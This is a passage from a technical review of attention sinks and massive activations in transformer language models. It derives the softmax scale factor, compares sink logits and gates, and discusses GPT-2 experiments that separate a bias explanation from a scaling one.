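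The values of 520 and 153 still exceed 100, the usual minimum for a massive activation. The clearest case of sinks without massive activations is therefore the model whose largest activation is 92, which has a sink in 42 per cent of its heads. That model computes its value vectors from the unnormalised hidden state, so a massive activation would enter the head's output directly, which may be why none develops during training.

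The quadratic amplifier isn't essential either. GELU blocks, an older feed-forward design that doesn't multiply two linear functions, produce massive activations about as large as the baseline's. With linear blocks or attention alone, the large values build up gradually over many layers and reach less than a fifth of the baseline's peak.

Softmax alone does not cause activations in the thousands, because the largest activation varies about fortyfold between models that all use it. Gu and colleagues' unnormalised sigmoid models had almost no sinks and no massive activations, so the fixed sum of softmax weights probably encourages sinks, and pre-norm models then build them with massive activations. An and colleagues' claim that the activations are a side effect of softmax holds only if the explanation also includes pre-norm. Large activations also do not guarantee many sinks, since training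 only on predictions with long contexts cut the sink ratio to 13 per cent while the largest activation rose to 38,470.

### Why training makes the values so large

Because normalisation limits the effect of further growth, the need for a high logit can't explain values in the thousands. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to the sink's value vector is

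$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\text{sink}}} = \sum_t a_{t,\text{sink}}\; g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output at position $t$. Many later tokens give the sink a large weight, so their gradients accumulate there. On the way back through RMSNorm, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the hidden state. Making the sink token's hidden state ten times larger therefore reduces this gradient about tenfold.

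Chen and Yao tested the idea by replacing each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\;v,$$

where $C$ is a positive number that each head learns. This leaves long value vectors nearly unchanged, but shrinks short ones and the gradients that pass through them. In models of about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, the sinks remained strong while the first token's hidden state became much smaller. The result fits their explanation but doesn't isolate it. The change also makes the sink's value smaller in the forward pass, so the model may need less help from massive activations to write nothing.

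Gradient reduction depends on the size of the whole vector, so it does not explain why a few dimensions account for most of that size. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) checked this in a model with 51 million parameters in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. Removing the model's largest activation changed the token's root mean square by only about 5 per cent. The gradient changed in inverse proportion to the root mean square, whichever large dimension they removed.

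The optimiser may explain why large activations are concentrated in a few dimensions. *From Attention to Activation* attributes them to Adam's separate rescaling of each parameter's step. Plain gradient descent does not favour individual coordinates, because its steps rotate with the coordinate system. Adam's rescaling depends on the choice of coordinates, so it can favour large values in particular dimensions over the same length spread across many. The proposed remedy, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before Adam rescales them.

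McClendon and colleagues' measurements support a role for Adam. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients were far too weak to stop weight decay from shrinking the weights that produce the large dimensions, but they were strong enough after Adam rescaled them. Which dimensions become large seems to be a matter of chance, since three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no top-three dimension in common.

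Guo and colleagues' small models developed large hidden states only with Adam, which also suggests that the optimiser contributes to them. But Adam alone is not sufficient. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained their baseline with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. When they changed the normalisation and kept the training recipe the same, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92.

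### How sinks and massive activations divide the work

Shangwen Sun and colleagues distinguish the global role of massive activations from the local role of attention sinks. Massive activations give the sink token nearly the same vector in all the middle layers, so they work like extra parameters that every head can use. Sinks operate within individual heads and change how much each one draws on the rest of the text.

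According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), attention to a sink reduces mixing among ordinary tokens, because less weight remains for them to attend to one another, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens. A plausible reason for the second effect is that massive activations erase most of the sink token's content during normalisation, so heads that attend to the sink do not copy that content to other tokens.

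An intervention supports this division. When the researchers completely suppressed massive activations, removing the sink token's value vector restored the attention sinks. A head can therefore use a sink without massive activations if something else keeps the sink token's content out of the head's output.

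## How a dominant token scales the rest of a head's output

The more attention weight a sink token takes, the less remains for the other tokens. Their weights stay in the same proportion to one another, so if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head outputs nearly the same mixture at a smaller magnitude. This is the scaling An and colleagues refer to. It follows from the algebra of softmax in any head with such a token, but that does not show that trained models develop the token because they need the scaling.

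### How the output splits in two

Suppose that for query $i$ the sink token has logit $s_{\text{sink}}$ and attention weight $a$. Let $R$ be the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over all other visible tokens, so that the softmax denominator is $R + e^{s_{\text{sink}}}$. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* derives the scale factor by multiplying and dividing each of the other weights by $R$:

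$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{R + e^{s_{\text{sink}}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{R}\cdot\frac{R}{R + e^{s_{\text{sink}}}} = \tilde a_{ij}\,(1-a)$$

Here $\tilde a_{ij}$ is the weight that token $j$ would get if the sink token were absent. The other factor is the same for every token. It is the share of the denominator that does not come from the sink, which is $1-a$. The head's output is therefore

$$o_i = a\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a)\,\bar o_i,\qquad \bar o_i = \sum_{j\neq\text{sink}} \tilde a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

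This is exact. If $v_{\text{sink}}$ is near zero, only the second term matters, and the output is an ordinary softmax average over the other tokens multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of $R/(R+e^{s_{\text{sink}}})$ by $R$ turns that number into a sigmoid:

$$1-a = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_{\text{sink}}-\ln R}} = \sigma(\ln R - s_{\text{sink}})$$

The term $\ln R$ is the log-sum-exp of the other logits. It is never below the largest of them and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of their number. The scale factor is one half when $\ln R$ equals the sink's logit, approaches 1 as $\ln R$ rises above that logit, and approaches 0 as it falls below.

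For example, let the sink have a logit of 5 and let three other tokens be visible:

| Logits of the other tokens | $\ln R$ | Scale factor | Relative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.41 | 0.07 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 6, 1, 0 | 6.01 | 0.73 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

In the first row no token matches the query well, and the head's output is 7 per cent of what it would be without the sink. Raising the best match's logit from 2 to 6 increases the factor to 0.73, but it also changes the mixture, which now consists almost entirely of that token. In the third row all three logits are 4 higher than in the first, so the mixture is the same and only its strength differs. Lowering the sink's logit from 5 to 1 in the first row would have the same effect.

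Without the sink token, the first and third rows would give identical outputs, because softmax weights depend only on differences between logits. The sink provides a fixed point of comparison, so the head's output also reflects how well the query matches the text as a whole.

### What the factor depends on

The factor is context-dependent in the sense that it depends on the query and on every visible key. Two tokens in the same text can therefore have different factors in the same head, as can the same word in two different texts. A small increase in the logit of token $j$ raises the factor at the rate $a(1-a)\,\tilde a_{ij}$, so the best-matching tokens affect the factor most, and no token affects it much when the factor is already close to 0 or 1.

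The sink's logit also depends on the query, but perhaps only slightly. Guo and colleagues appended each of 128 random tokens to a short text and recorded its logits for all the keys in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. The logits for the two sink tokens, the first token and the full stop, varied much less than those for the other keys. The measurement covers only one layer and one phrase, but if this holds generally, the sink's logit works almost like a constant threshold, and most of the variation in the factor comes from $\ln R$.

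The factor also rises with the length of the text if the existing logits stay the same, because every extra key adds a positive amount to $R$. With a sink logit of 5 and all other logits at 0, the factor is 0.06 for 10 other tokens, 0.50 for 148 and 0.87 for 1,000. Such a head becomes active even though no key matches its query. The damage is limited only if the value vectors largely cancel when averaged.

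### When the sink's value is not zero

If the sink token has an appreciable value vector, the term $a\,v_{\text{sink}}$ adds a bias to the output. An equivalent form makes the effect easier to see:

$$o_i = v_{\text{sink}} + (1-a)\,(\bar o_i - v_{\text{sink}})$$

As the factor $1-a$ falls from 1 to 0, the output moves in a straight line from $\bar o_i$ to $v_{\text{sink}}$. A head that is switched off therefore still writes $v_{\text{sink}}$. Massive activations make this vector nearly the same in every text, so the bias $a\,v_{\text{sink}}$ has an almost constant direction, while its size varies with the query.

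How small the sink's value has to be depends on the factor. The bias is shorter than the scaled average only if

$$\frac{\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert}{\lVert \bar o_i\rVert} < \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

When the factor is 0.07, the right-hand side is 0.075, so the sink's value must be less than about a thirteenth as long as the average. The sink in Fesser and colleagues' synthetic task, with a ratio of about 1/125, would easily meet this condition. The first token in the small model from *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, with a ratio of 0.42, would not, but it receives so little weight on average that even a value of normal length would add little to the output.

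Results from larger models also suggest that the approximation is good only in some heads. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports average scores on nine benchmarks after setting the first token's value to zero:

| Heads changed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 66.9 |
| Those with an average sink weight above 0.75 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| All | 64.1 | 65.9 |

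Changing all heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.4 to 50.3. The paper describes the drop from changing all heads as negligible, which is hard to accept for this model. The first token seems to act as a pure scale factor in heads with strong sinks, but its value matters in at least some of the others. The experiment does not show whether the model uses that value as a bias or as information about the text.

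A head can have several sinks, as in LLaMA2-7B, where a full stop or newline is usually a sink along with the first token. The factor scaling the other tokens' contribution is then one minus the sinks' combined weight, and each sink adds its own bias. Punctuation can collect information from the words before it, so a large weight on a full stop does not always mean the head is inactive. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* therefore suggests identifying such sinks by a large weight together with a short value vector.

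### The same term as part of the architecture

A model does not need a real token for this. Several designs add a term to softmax that plays the same part. If $S_i$ is the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over all real tokens, they all have the form

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j + e^{\beta_i}\,v'}{S_i + e^{\beta_i}},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the logit of the added term and $v'$ is its value:

| Design | Logit $\beta_i$ | Value $v'$ |
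|---|---|---|
| One added to the denominator | 0 | Zero |
| Sink logit | $b$, learned for each head | Zero |
| Learned key | $q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ | Zero |
| Learned key and value | $q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ | Learned |

The simplest design, from Miller's 2023 post *Attention Is Off by One*, adds 1 to the softmax denominator. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains that this leaves softmax almost unchanged when some logits are large, but allows the whole output to shrink when none are. The 1 equals $e^0$, so it has the same effect as an extra key with a logit of 0 and a value of zero. The scale factor is then $\sigma(\ln S_i)$.

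This fixes the threshold at zero for every head. To bring the factor down to 0.07, $\ln S_i$ must be about −2.6. With 1,000 visible tokens and equal logits, each logit would have to be about −9.5. A head can learn this, but its queries must match every ordinary key badly, and the match must get worse as the text grows.

A sink logit makes the threshold adjustable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a logit, a learned bias in each head's softmax denominator that allows the head to give no attention to any token. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so these biases make up 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters. Su and colleagues report the same design in the MiMo-V2-Flash model.

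According to *Heads of Security* (2026), gpt-oss discards the weight on the added term before applying the weights to the value vectors, and does not rescale the remaining weights. The paper also notes that adding the same number to all the real tokens' logits changes the added term's weight, unless that number is also added to the sink logit. This is the difference between the first and third rows of the three-token example.

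Because the sink logit is constant, its effect varies with the number of visible tokens. In gpt-oss, layers that attend to only the latest 128 tokens alternate with layers that attend to the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens. If all the real logits are equal, the number of keys adds at most 4.9 to $\ln S_i$ in the 128-token layers and up to 11.8 in the others. A sink logit that keeps a head inactive in a short text may therefore fail to do so in a long one, but only in the layers that attend to the whole text.

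A learned key makes the threshold depend on the query, as a real sink token does. Su and colleagues' formula for this adds a learned matrix to the existing keys. But if every key receives the same vector, all the logits of a query shift equally and softmax cancels the change. The learned vector has to be an extra key to act as a scale factor.

Adding a learned value as well brings back the bias. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) contrasts this key–value bias, which Sun and colleagues studied, with the sink logit of gpt-oss, which has no value vector and so cannot store a bias. The paper hypothesises that gpt-oss therefore still uses massive activations on the first token to store one.

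Adding a sink logit does not guarantee that a real token stops acting as a sink. In DeepSeek-V4, which has such logits, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that the first token can still receive substantial attention. The scale factor for the remaining tokens then depends on both:

$$\frac{R}{R + e^{s_{\text{sink}}} + e^{b}}$$

### Why a sink is equivalent to a sigmoid gate

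When the added value is zero, dividing the general formula by $S_i$ gives

$$o_i = \sigma(\ln S_i - \beta_i)\,\sum_j \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{S_i}\,v_j.$$

Adding a sink logit is thus exactly equivalent to multiplying the output of ordinary softmax attention by a sigmoid. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention already compute $\ln S_i$, so *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* runs one unchanged and multiplies its output by $\sigma(\ln S_i - b)$, instead of using slower special code for the sink logit.

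The converse holds only if the added logit can take any value for each query. Suppose a gate multiplies a head's output by $g_i$, a number strictly between 0 and 1. An extra key with a value of zero reproduces it exactly if its logit is

$$\beta_i = \ln S_i - \ln\frac{g_i}{1-g_i},$$

because then $\sigma(\ln S_i - \beta_i) = g_i$. A constant $b$ cannot follow this formula from query to query. A learned key cannot do so in general either, since its logit is a linear function of the query while $\ln S_i$ is not. Every sink with zero value is therefore a gate, but a gate that computes its multiplier directly from the hidden state can do things that a sink cannot.

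### What the scaling cannot do

The factor is a single number for each head and query, so it strengthens or weakens useful and useless content alike. For example, in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the document in its context that answers a question. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the content of one late layer's attention output changed much more than its size. The share of the output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output became only 36 per cent shorter.

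A scale factor cannot fix this. With 5,000 documents, the original model ranked the right document first for 18.8 per cent of questions, and a version with a learned sink logit in each layer did so for 21.2 per cent. Multiplying all logits by a number that grows with the size of the collection sharpens the relative weights, and this raised the figure to 33.8 per cent.

For a given query, adding documents increases $S_i$, which moves the factor closer to 1, so the sink logit reduces the output less. Gollapudi and colleagues expected it to reduce the output more often in large collections, where attention is diffuse, but it could only reduce the output more there if the model also learned to produce lower logits.

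The factor cannot exceed 1, so a sink can weaken a head's output but not amplify it. This is a minor restriction, since training can enlarge the value vectors and let the sink scale them down when necessary. A more serious restriction is that the same logits determine both what a head reads and how strongly it writes. For a query whose best match has a logit of 6, as in the second row of the example, the sink's logit would have to rise from 5 to 8.6 to give a factor of 0.07. If the sink's logit is nearly constant, as in OLMo, a head cannot find a strong match and also keep its output small. *Affine-Scaled Attention* similarly states that a learned term in the denominator gives limited control over the weights.

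Using a real token as the sink may have another drawback. For the sink to get a high logit, queries must point towards its key, and the other keys must point elsewhere to avoid competing with it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* plots queries and keys from texts of about 2,000 tokens and finds this division in models with ordinary attention, but not in gpt-oss or in models with explicit gates. The paper argues that the division leaves less room for telling the remaining tokens apart. The plots cover only two dimensions of each head, so they cannot show how much room the other dimensions leave.

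### Two heads that switch on and off

Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, counting from zero, is active on code and dormant on prose. Its scale factor is close to zero on Wikipedia text and rises on code from GitHub.

A near-zero factor would explain why removing the head's output hardly affected the model's predictions on Wikipedia. Other heads might supply the same information, so this result alone does not prove that the output was near zero, but together with the attention pattern it makes that the most likely explanation. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its condition is easy to interpret, and they describe others whose conditions are less clear.

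The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B switches between two states from one token to the next, which Barbero and colleagues compare to an if–else statement. A single strong match both selects the apostrophe and raises the scale factor. The apostrophe also has a long value vector, which further increases the difference between the two states.

This head is in the model's first layer, so no earlier block can have built massive activations on the start token. The token's own embedding must be enough to give it a suitable key and a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues add that this switching works for texts like those in training, and that all such mechanisms will eventually disperse as the context grows.

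Both examples are mainly evidence of switching, because the factor is near zero in one state and much higher in the other. A head that regulated its output finely would also have to use the values in between, and neither example shows that the model depends on those.

### Attention weight is not contribution

An attention map, the usual picture of a head's weights, can be misleading when the head has a sink. In the first row of the example, the sink has a weight of 0.93 and the best-matching token 0.05. If the best-matching token's value has length 1 and the sink's has length 1/125, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.007 and the best-matching token one of length 0.046. The best-matching token contributes about six times as much as the sink, even though it looks almost irrelevant in the map.

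As *Abstention and Noise Filtering* summarises Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), a token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. The length is most informative when measured after the output matrix is applied, as Guo and colleagues do, because the head adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. Even then, the contributions of different tokens can partly cancel, so their lengths do not add up to the length of the output.

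Deleting the sink's column from the map and rescaling the rest recovers the relative weights $\tilde a_{ij}$ but loses the scale factor. The relative weights are the same in the first and third rows of the example, even though one output is more than eleven times as large as the other, so a complete description needs both the relative weights and the scale factor.

Value lengths also show that scaling does not require a single dominant token. Write each value vector as its length $\ell_j$ times a direction $u_j$. Then

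$$o_i = Z_i\sum_j \frac{a_{ij}\,\ell_j}{Z_i}\,u_j,\qquad Z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\ell_j.$$

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* proves the same decomposition for any non-negative multipliers on the value vectors. Here $Z_i$ is the attention-weighted average length of the value vectors. A head that spreads 0.9 of its attention over thirty commas with tiny value vectors can have as small an output as a head that puts 0.9 on the first token, but none of the commas would exceed the usual threshold for a sink.

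*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* measures a head's importance by averaging its scale factor over many tokens. On 500 mathematics problems, it finds that a few heads in each model have high averages while many are almost inactive. The paper also reports training models with a penalty on uneven averages. In a 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention, this raised the average benchmark score from 45.5 to 46.8.

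But a low average does not mean a head is unnecessary. The apostrophe head is inactive wherever there is no apostrophe, and a head specialised in code may look inactive on mathematics problems written in prose.

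## An experiment that separates bias from scaling

A dominant token shrinks the contribution of the other tokens to a head's output. Unless its value vector is exactly zero, it also adds a vector of its own. Sun and colleagues explained massive activations by the added vector, which they regard as a fixed bias. An and colleagues explained them by the shrinking, and trained five versions of GPT-2 to separate the two effects.

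### Evidence for a fixed bias

A bias is a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, like $b$ in $y = Wx + b$. Massive activations resemble constants because their values hardly change between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1 per cent of the mean.

Sun and colleagues changed these values in the hidden states where they first appear and let the later layers run as usual. They measured perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five question-answering tests:

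| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Both models did no better than guessing on the tests when the massive activations were set to zero. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The models therefore need the massive activations, but not the small variations in them. CLIP, a vision transformer, showed the same pattern.

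Sun and colleagues also computed the vector that the sink tokens add to the attention output in LLaMA2-7B. The vector was nearly the same for all later tokens in a text and hardly differed between four prompts. They concluded that the model uses massive activations to build a constant bias into attention.

These results are also compatible with scaling. A constant activation gives the sink token a constant key, but the attention weight on that key still depends on the query and on the other keys. Suppose the sink's weight rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The vector it adds grows by only 10 per cent, so it would look almost constant, but the factor that scales the other tokens' contribution falls tenfold, from 0.10 to 0.01.

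### GPT-2 with a built-in bias

If models develop massive activations to obtain a bias, a model that is given a bias should not need them. Sun and colleagues gave each head of GPT-2 an extra key $k'$ and an extra value $v'$, both learned and independent of the text. They compared this model with a standard GPT-2 and with one with a learned sink token at the start of every text. They trained each model for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens.

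All three models scored 3.04 on validation text. Sun and colleagues call this perplexity, but it is more plausibly the loss, which would mean a perplexity of about 21. Massive activations formed in the standard model and in the one with the sink token, but not in the model with the extra key and value. In that model, most of the attention weight went to the extra key, even in the first layer.

Sun and colleagues took this as support for the bias hypothesis. But an extra key that takes most of the attention also scales down everything else, so the model gained a scale factor along with the bias. They tried three other changes, and massive activations formed with each:

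- They added a learned constant vector $v'$ to each head's output.
- They set the extra key and value to zero, which amounts to adding 1 to the softmax denominator.
- They added a learned number to each logit that depends only on the positions of the two tokens.

The first of these results is evidence against the idea that sinks only supply a fixed bias. If the model needed only a constant vector, $v'$ should have supplied it. The original GPT-2 also has learned constants in its value and output layers but still develops sinks.

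### The five models

An and colleagues considered whether the outliers act as fixed biases, biases whose strength depends on the context, or context-dependent scale factors. The second idea came from the wide variation in attention to sink tokens, and the third from those tokens' small value vectors.

To compare the five models, let $\bar o_i$ be the output of ordinary softmax attention for query $i$, and let $S_i$ be the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over the real tokens. The extra key has the logit $s'_i = q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and the weight

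$$a'_i = \frac{e^{s'_i}}{S_i + e^{s'_i}}.$$

The models then differ as follows:

| Model | Head output | Added to standard attention | Activation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\bar o_i$ | Nothing | Yes |
| Fixed bias | $\bar o_i + v'$ | A constant vector | Yes |
| Context-dependent bias | $\bar o_i + a'_i v'$ | A vector of varying strength | Yes |
| Key–value bias | $(1-a'_i)\,\bar o_i + a'_i v'$ | The same vector and a scale factor | No |
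| Explicit scale factor | $g_i\,\bar o_i$ | A scale factor only | No |

The key–value bias is Sun and colleagues' extra key and value. The most informative comparison is between this model and the one with a context-dependent bias. Written out in full, their outputs are

$$\sum_j \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{S_i}\,v_j + \frac{e^{s'_i}}{S_i+e^{s'_i}}\,v' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{S_i+e^{s'_i}}\,v_j + \frac{e^{s'_i}}{S_i+e^{s'_i}}\,v'.$$

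A separate softmax produces the context-dependent bias, so the real tokens' weights still sum to one. The key–value bias adds a term to the real tokens' softmax denominator, so their weights sum to only $1 - a'_i$. If $a'_i$ is 0.9, both models add $0.9\,v'$, but the key–value bias also shrinks the ordinary output to a tenth of its size, while the context-dependent bias leaves it unchanged.

Only this second model can make a head write almost nothing whatever the text. This requires a large $a'_i$ and a small $v'$. A context-dependent bias could cancel the ordinary output only if that output happened to point opposite to $v'$.

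The explicit scale factor removes the bias altogether. An and colleagues write it as $S_c(x)$ and describe it as learnable and context-dependent, but give no formula. The README of their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *systematic-outliers* (2025), points to a folder of training scripts but does not define the factor either.

The factor is probably one number per head and token, judging by the rise in parameters from 123.59 to 123.70 million. GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads and hidden states of 768 numbers, so one linear function of the hidden state per head would add 12 × 12 × 768 = 110,592 parameters, which matches the increase. A single factor per layer would add only 9,216, and a separate factor for every channel about 7 million. A sigmoid may keep the factor between 0 and 1, but it would not change the parameter count. Without such a limit, the factor could also amplify a head's output,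 which a sink cannot do.

### What the five models showed

An and colleagues trained the models with the same code base and number of steps as Sun and colleagues. They plotted the activations of each model and the three largest magnitudes in every layer. Outliers appeared in the standard model and in both models that had only a bias, but not in the models with a key–value bias or an explicit scale factor.

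The results for the constant vector and the extra key repeat what Sun and colleagues had found. The new finding is that, in this small model, the context-dependent bias tested is not enough to prevent outliers, while an explicit scale factor is enough without any bias.

An and colleagues also trained a 120-million-parameter TinyLLaMA model with the explicit scale factor and again found no outliers. They did not repeat the two bias models in TinyLLaMA, so the contrast between bias and scaling was tested only in GPT-2. This matters because GPT-2 has learned position vectors, which Llama models lack, and its sink forms through a different circuit.

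### Compression and training speed

An and colleagues also compared how well the standard GPT-2 and the one with the explicit scale factor withstand compression. They either stored the weights in 8 bits or set the smallest 50 per cent of them to zero, and measured perplexity on WikiText2:

| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit weights | Half the weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.24 | 93.44 | 7,235.68 |
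| Explicit scale factor | 26.95 | 29.22 | 39.47 |

The 8-bit method, AbsMax, divides the range up to the largest absolute weight into 127 equal steps. If one weight is 1,000 times the average size, each step is about eight times the average, and most ordinary weights round to zero. Removing such outliers therefore makes the steps finer.

The pruning result is harder to explain, because this method keeps the largest weights. Pruning may damage the circuit that builds the massive activations. Sun and colleagues' interventions show that losing those activations can ruin a model that depends on them.

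The model with the scale factor also learned faster early in training, but the final validation losses were similar. The faster start fits the scaling hypothesis, because an explicit factor is available from the first step, while a standard model must first develop a token with a high logit and a small value vector. This is weak evidence, though, since many unrelated changes also speed up early training.

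The compression results are useful in practice, but they do not help decide between bias and scaling, because An and colleagues did not compress the model with the key–value bias or either of the bias-only models. They also compressed only the weights, to 8 bits, so the test does not measure how much the absence of activation outliers would help if the activations were compressed too.

### How far the inference goes

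The sigmoid experiments left open why removing the fixed sum makes sinks disappear. Adding an explicit scale factor helps explain this, because the outliers disappear even though the attention weights still sum to one. The fixed sum therefore seems to matter because it prevents a head from reducing its output, not because the weight has to be assigned to some token.

This conclusion concerns activation outliers, which An and colleagues plotted. They do not report a sink ratio for any of the five models. The model with the key–value bias probably still has a dominant key in many heads, but that key is the extra one rather than a real token. Sun and colleagues found that most attention went to the extra key in their model with such a bias.

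If a substitute makes outliers unnecessary, they could have served the same function, but the substitute might instead prevent them in some other way. Chen and Yao, for example, argue that massive activations grow because gradients from many later tokens accumulate at the sink. A small scale factor weakens those gradients, and an extra key draws attention away from the first token, so less gradient reaches it. The bias-only models have neither effect. This explanation therefore predicts the same results for all five models as the scaling explanation does, although it does not explain why heads would learn a small scale factor or attend to the extra key.

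Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, suppressed outliers by limiting the values in the residual stream while training models of 2 billion parameters. Training diverged with limits of 100 and 10. With a limit of 1,000, the final loss was 1.970, compared with 1.964 without a limit. Adding a gate to attention made training stable even with a limit of 10, with an increase in loss of only 0.003. The gate therefore seems to replace some function of the outliers.

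But a hard limit is a crude intervention. One model from Shangwen Sun and colleagues had sinks but no massive activations, and it predicted text as well as the baseline without a gate. Massive activations may therefore be only one way to produce a token that does the scaling.

The failure of the zero key and value is a more direct problem for An and colleagues' conclusion. This method adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which gives each head a context-dependent scale factor but no bias, yet Sun and colleagues found that massive activations still formed. This is probably because the added term has a fixed logit of zero, so a head can shrink its output only if every ordinary logit is far below zero. It may be easier for training to produce a dominant token than to push all the logits that low.

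If that is right, a learned logit with no value vector should work better. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* reports that such a sink logit reduced the first token's share of the attention on real tokens to 0.5 per cent in a model of 124 million parameters. The length of the first token's value vector also recovered to 0.99 times the average for later tokens' value vectors. The paper does not measure massive activations, so it does not fully settle the point.

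GPT-OSS has sink logits without value vectors, and Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in it. This goes against the hypothesis that GPT-OSS would still need massive activations to store a bias. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe its sink logit as replacing an "input-independent bias in softmax attention". "Bias" here means a constant in the softmax denominator, which adds nothing to a head's output but scales it by a factor that varies with the context.

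The experiment also tests only a narrow kind of context-dependent bias, whose direction is fixed for each head. A more flexible bias could reproduce any scale factor, because adding $-(1-g_i)\,\bar o_i$ to the ordinary output gives exactly $g_i\,\bar o_i$. Bias and scaling are therefore distinct explanations only if the bias cannot depend on the content the head retrieves.

The experiment also does not show whether heads need fine control or only need to be turned on or off. Both models without outliers can turn a head off completely, and An and colleagues did not test a factor restricted to 0 and 1.

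Finally, the evidence comes from models of about 120 million parameters. An and colleagues present the outlier results as plots, without repeated runs or a table of the largest activations. The difference between values in the thousands and no outliers is probably too large to be chance, but it is much less certain that the contrast between bias and scaling holds at 7 or 70 billion parameters.

### Testing the factor in a trained model

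A more direct test would take a model that already has sinks and replace the scale factor in each head with its average over many texts, while keeping the vector that the sink adds and the relative weights of the ordinary tokens. If predictions became much worse, that would show the model depends on the factor's variation. If they hardly changed, a constant would be enough, and the head's output matrix could absorb it.

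The closest published tests change or measure something else. Sun and colleagues averaged the massive activations, which leaves the attention weights free to vary. An and colleagues report that attention to outlier tokens ranges from 20 to 95 per cent, which would correspond to scale factors between 0.80 and 0.05. But this range covers different heads as well as different tokens, so it could be just as wide if each head had its own constant factor, regardless of context.

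*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* measures the factor directly in LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but reports its average for each head. In the paper's own 2-billion-parameter models, the averages within a layer were very similar across datasets. This suggests that much of the variation is between heads, and is evidence against most heads responding strongly to the type of text.

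Such averages can still hide large changes from one token to the next. A head with a factor of 0.05 on 90% of tokens and 0.95 on the rest has an average of 0.14, and that average would be the same in every dataset with the same mix of tokens. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B switches in roughly this way. Measuring the spread of the factor within each head would show how common such heads are.

Fesser and colleagues ran a test closer to averaging in vision transformers. They replaced each sink's value vector with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image. For sinks with very small values, neither change affected the final representations much, but removing attention to the sink was much more disruptive. The amount of attention on these sinks therefore matters even though their content does not, as the scaling hypothesis predicts. The test does not show whether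 that amount has to vary, because a constant weight on the sink might have worked as well.

When a sink's value had ordinary length, replacing it with the average sink value or another image's sink value changed the representations much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. These sinks add nearly the same vector for every image, much like the fixed bias that Sun and colleagues proposed. Both kinds of sink occur in the same model, so bias may explain some heads and scaling others.

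Training with different kinds of gate is roughly equivalent to freezing the factor. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that gates removed sinks only when they were computed from the current hidden state.

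## Tests with explicit gates

An and colleagues' explicit scale factor is a gate, a learned multiplier on a head's output, and GPT-2 developed no activation outliers with it. Researchers can test what the gate must depend on by restricting it, for example by giving every head the same gate or by computing it from position alone. If sinks persist under a restricted gate, the scale factor probably depends on whatever the restriction removed.

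### Early gates in small models

Bondarenko and colleagues tried a gate in 2023 as an alternative to clipped softmax. The gate multiplies each head's output for a token by the sigmoid of a linear function of that token's hidden state. Each head's gate uses only that head's slice of the hidden state, so the gates add only 780 parameters per layer in BERT. The largest activation fell from 735 to 39 in BERT, from 340 to 8.7 in OPT-125m and from 359 to 80 in the vision transformer. All three gated models also predicted slightly better than their ungated versions.

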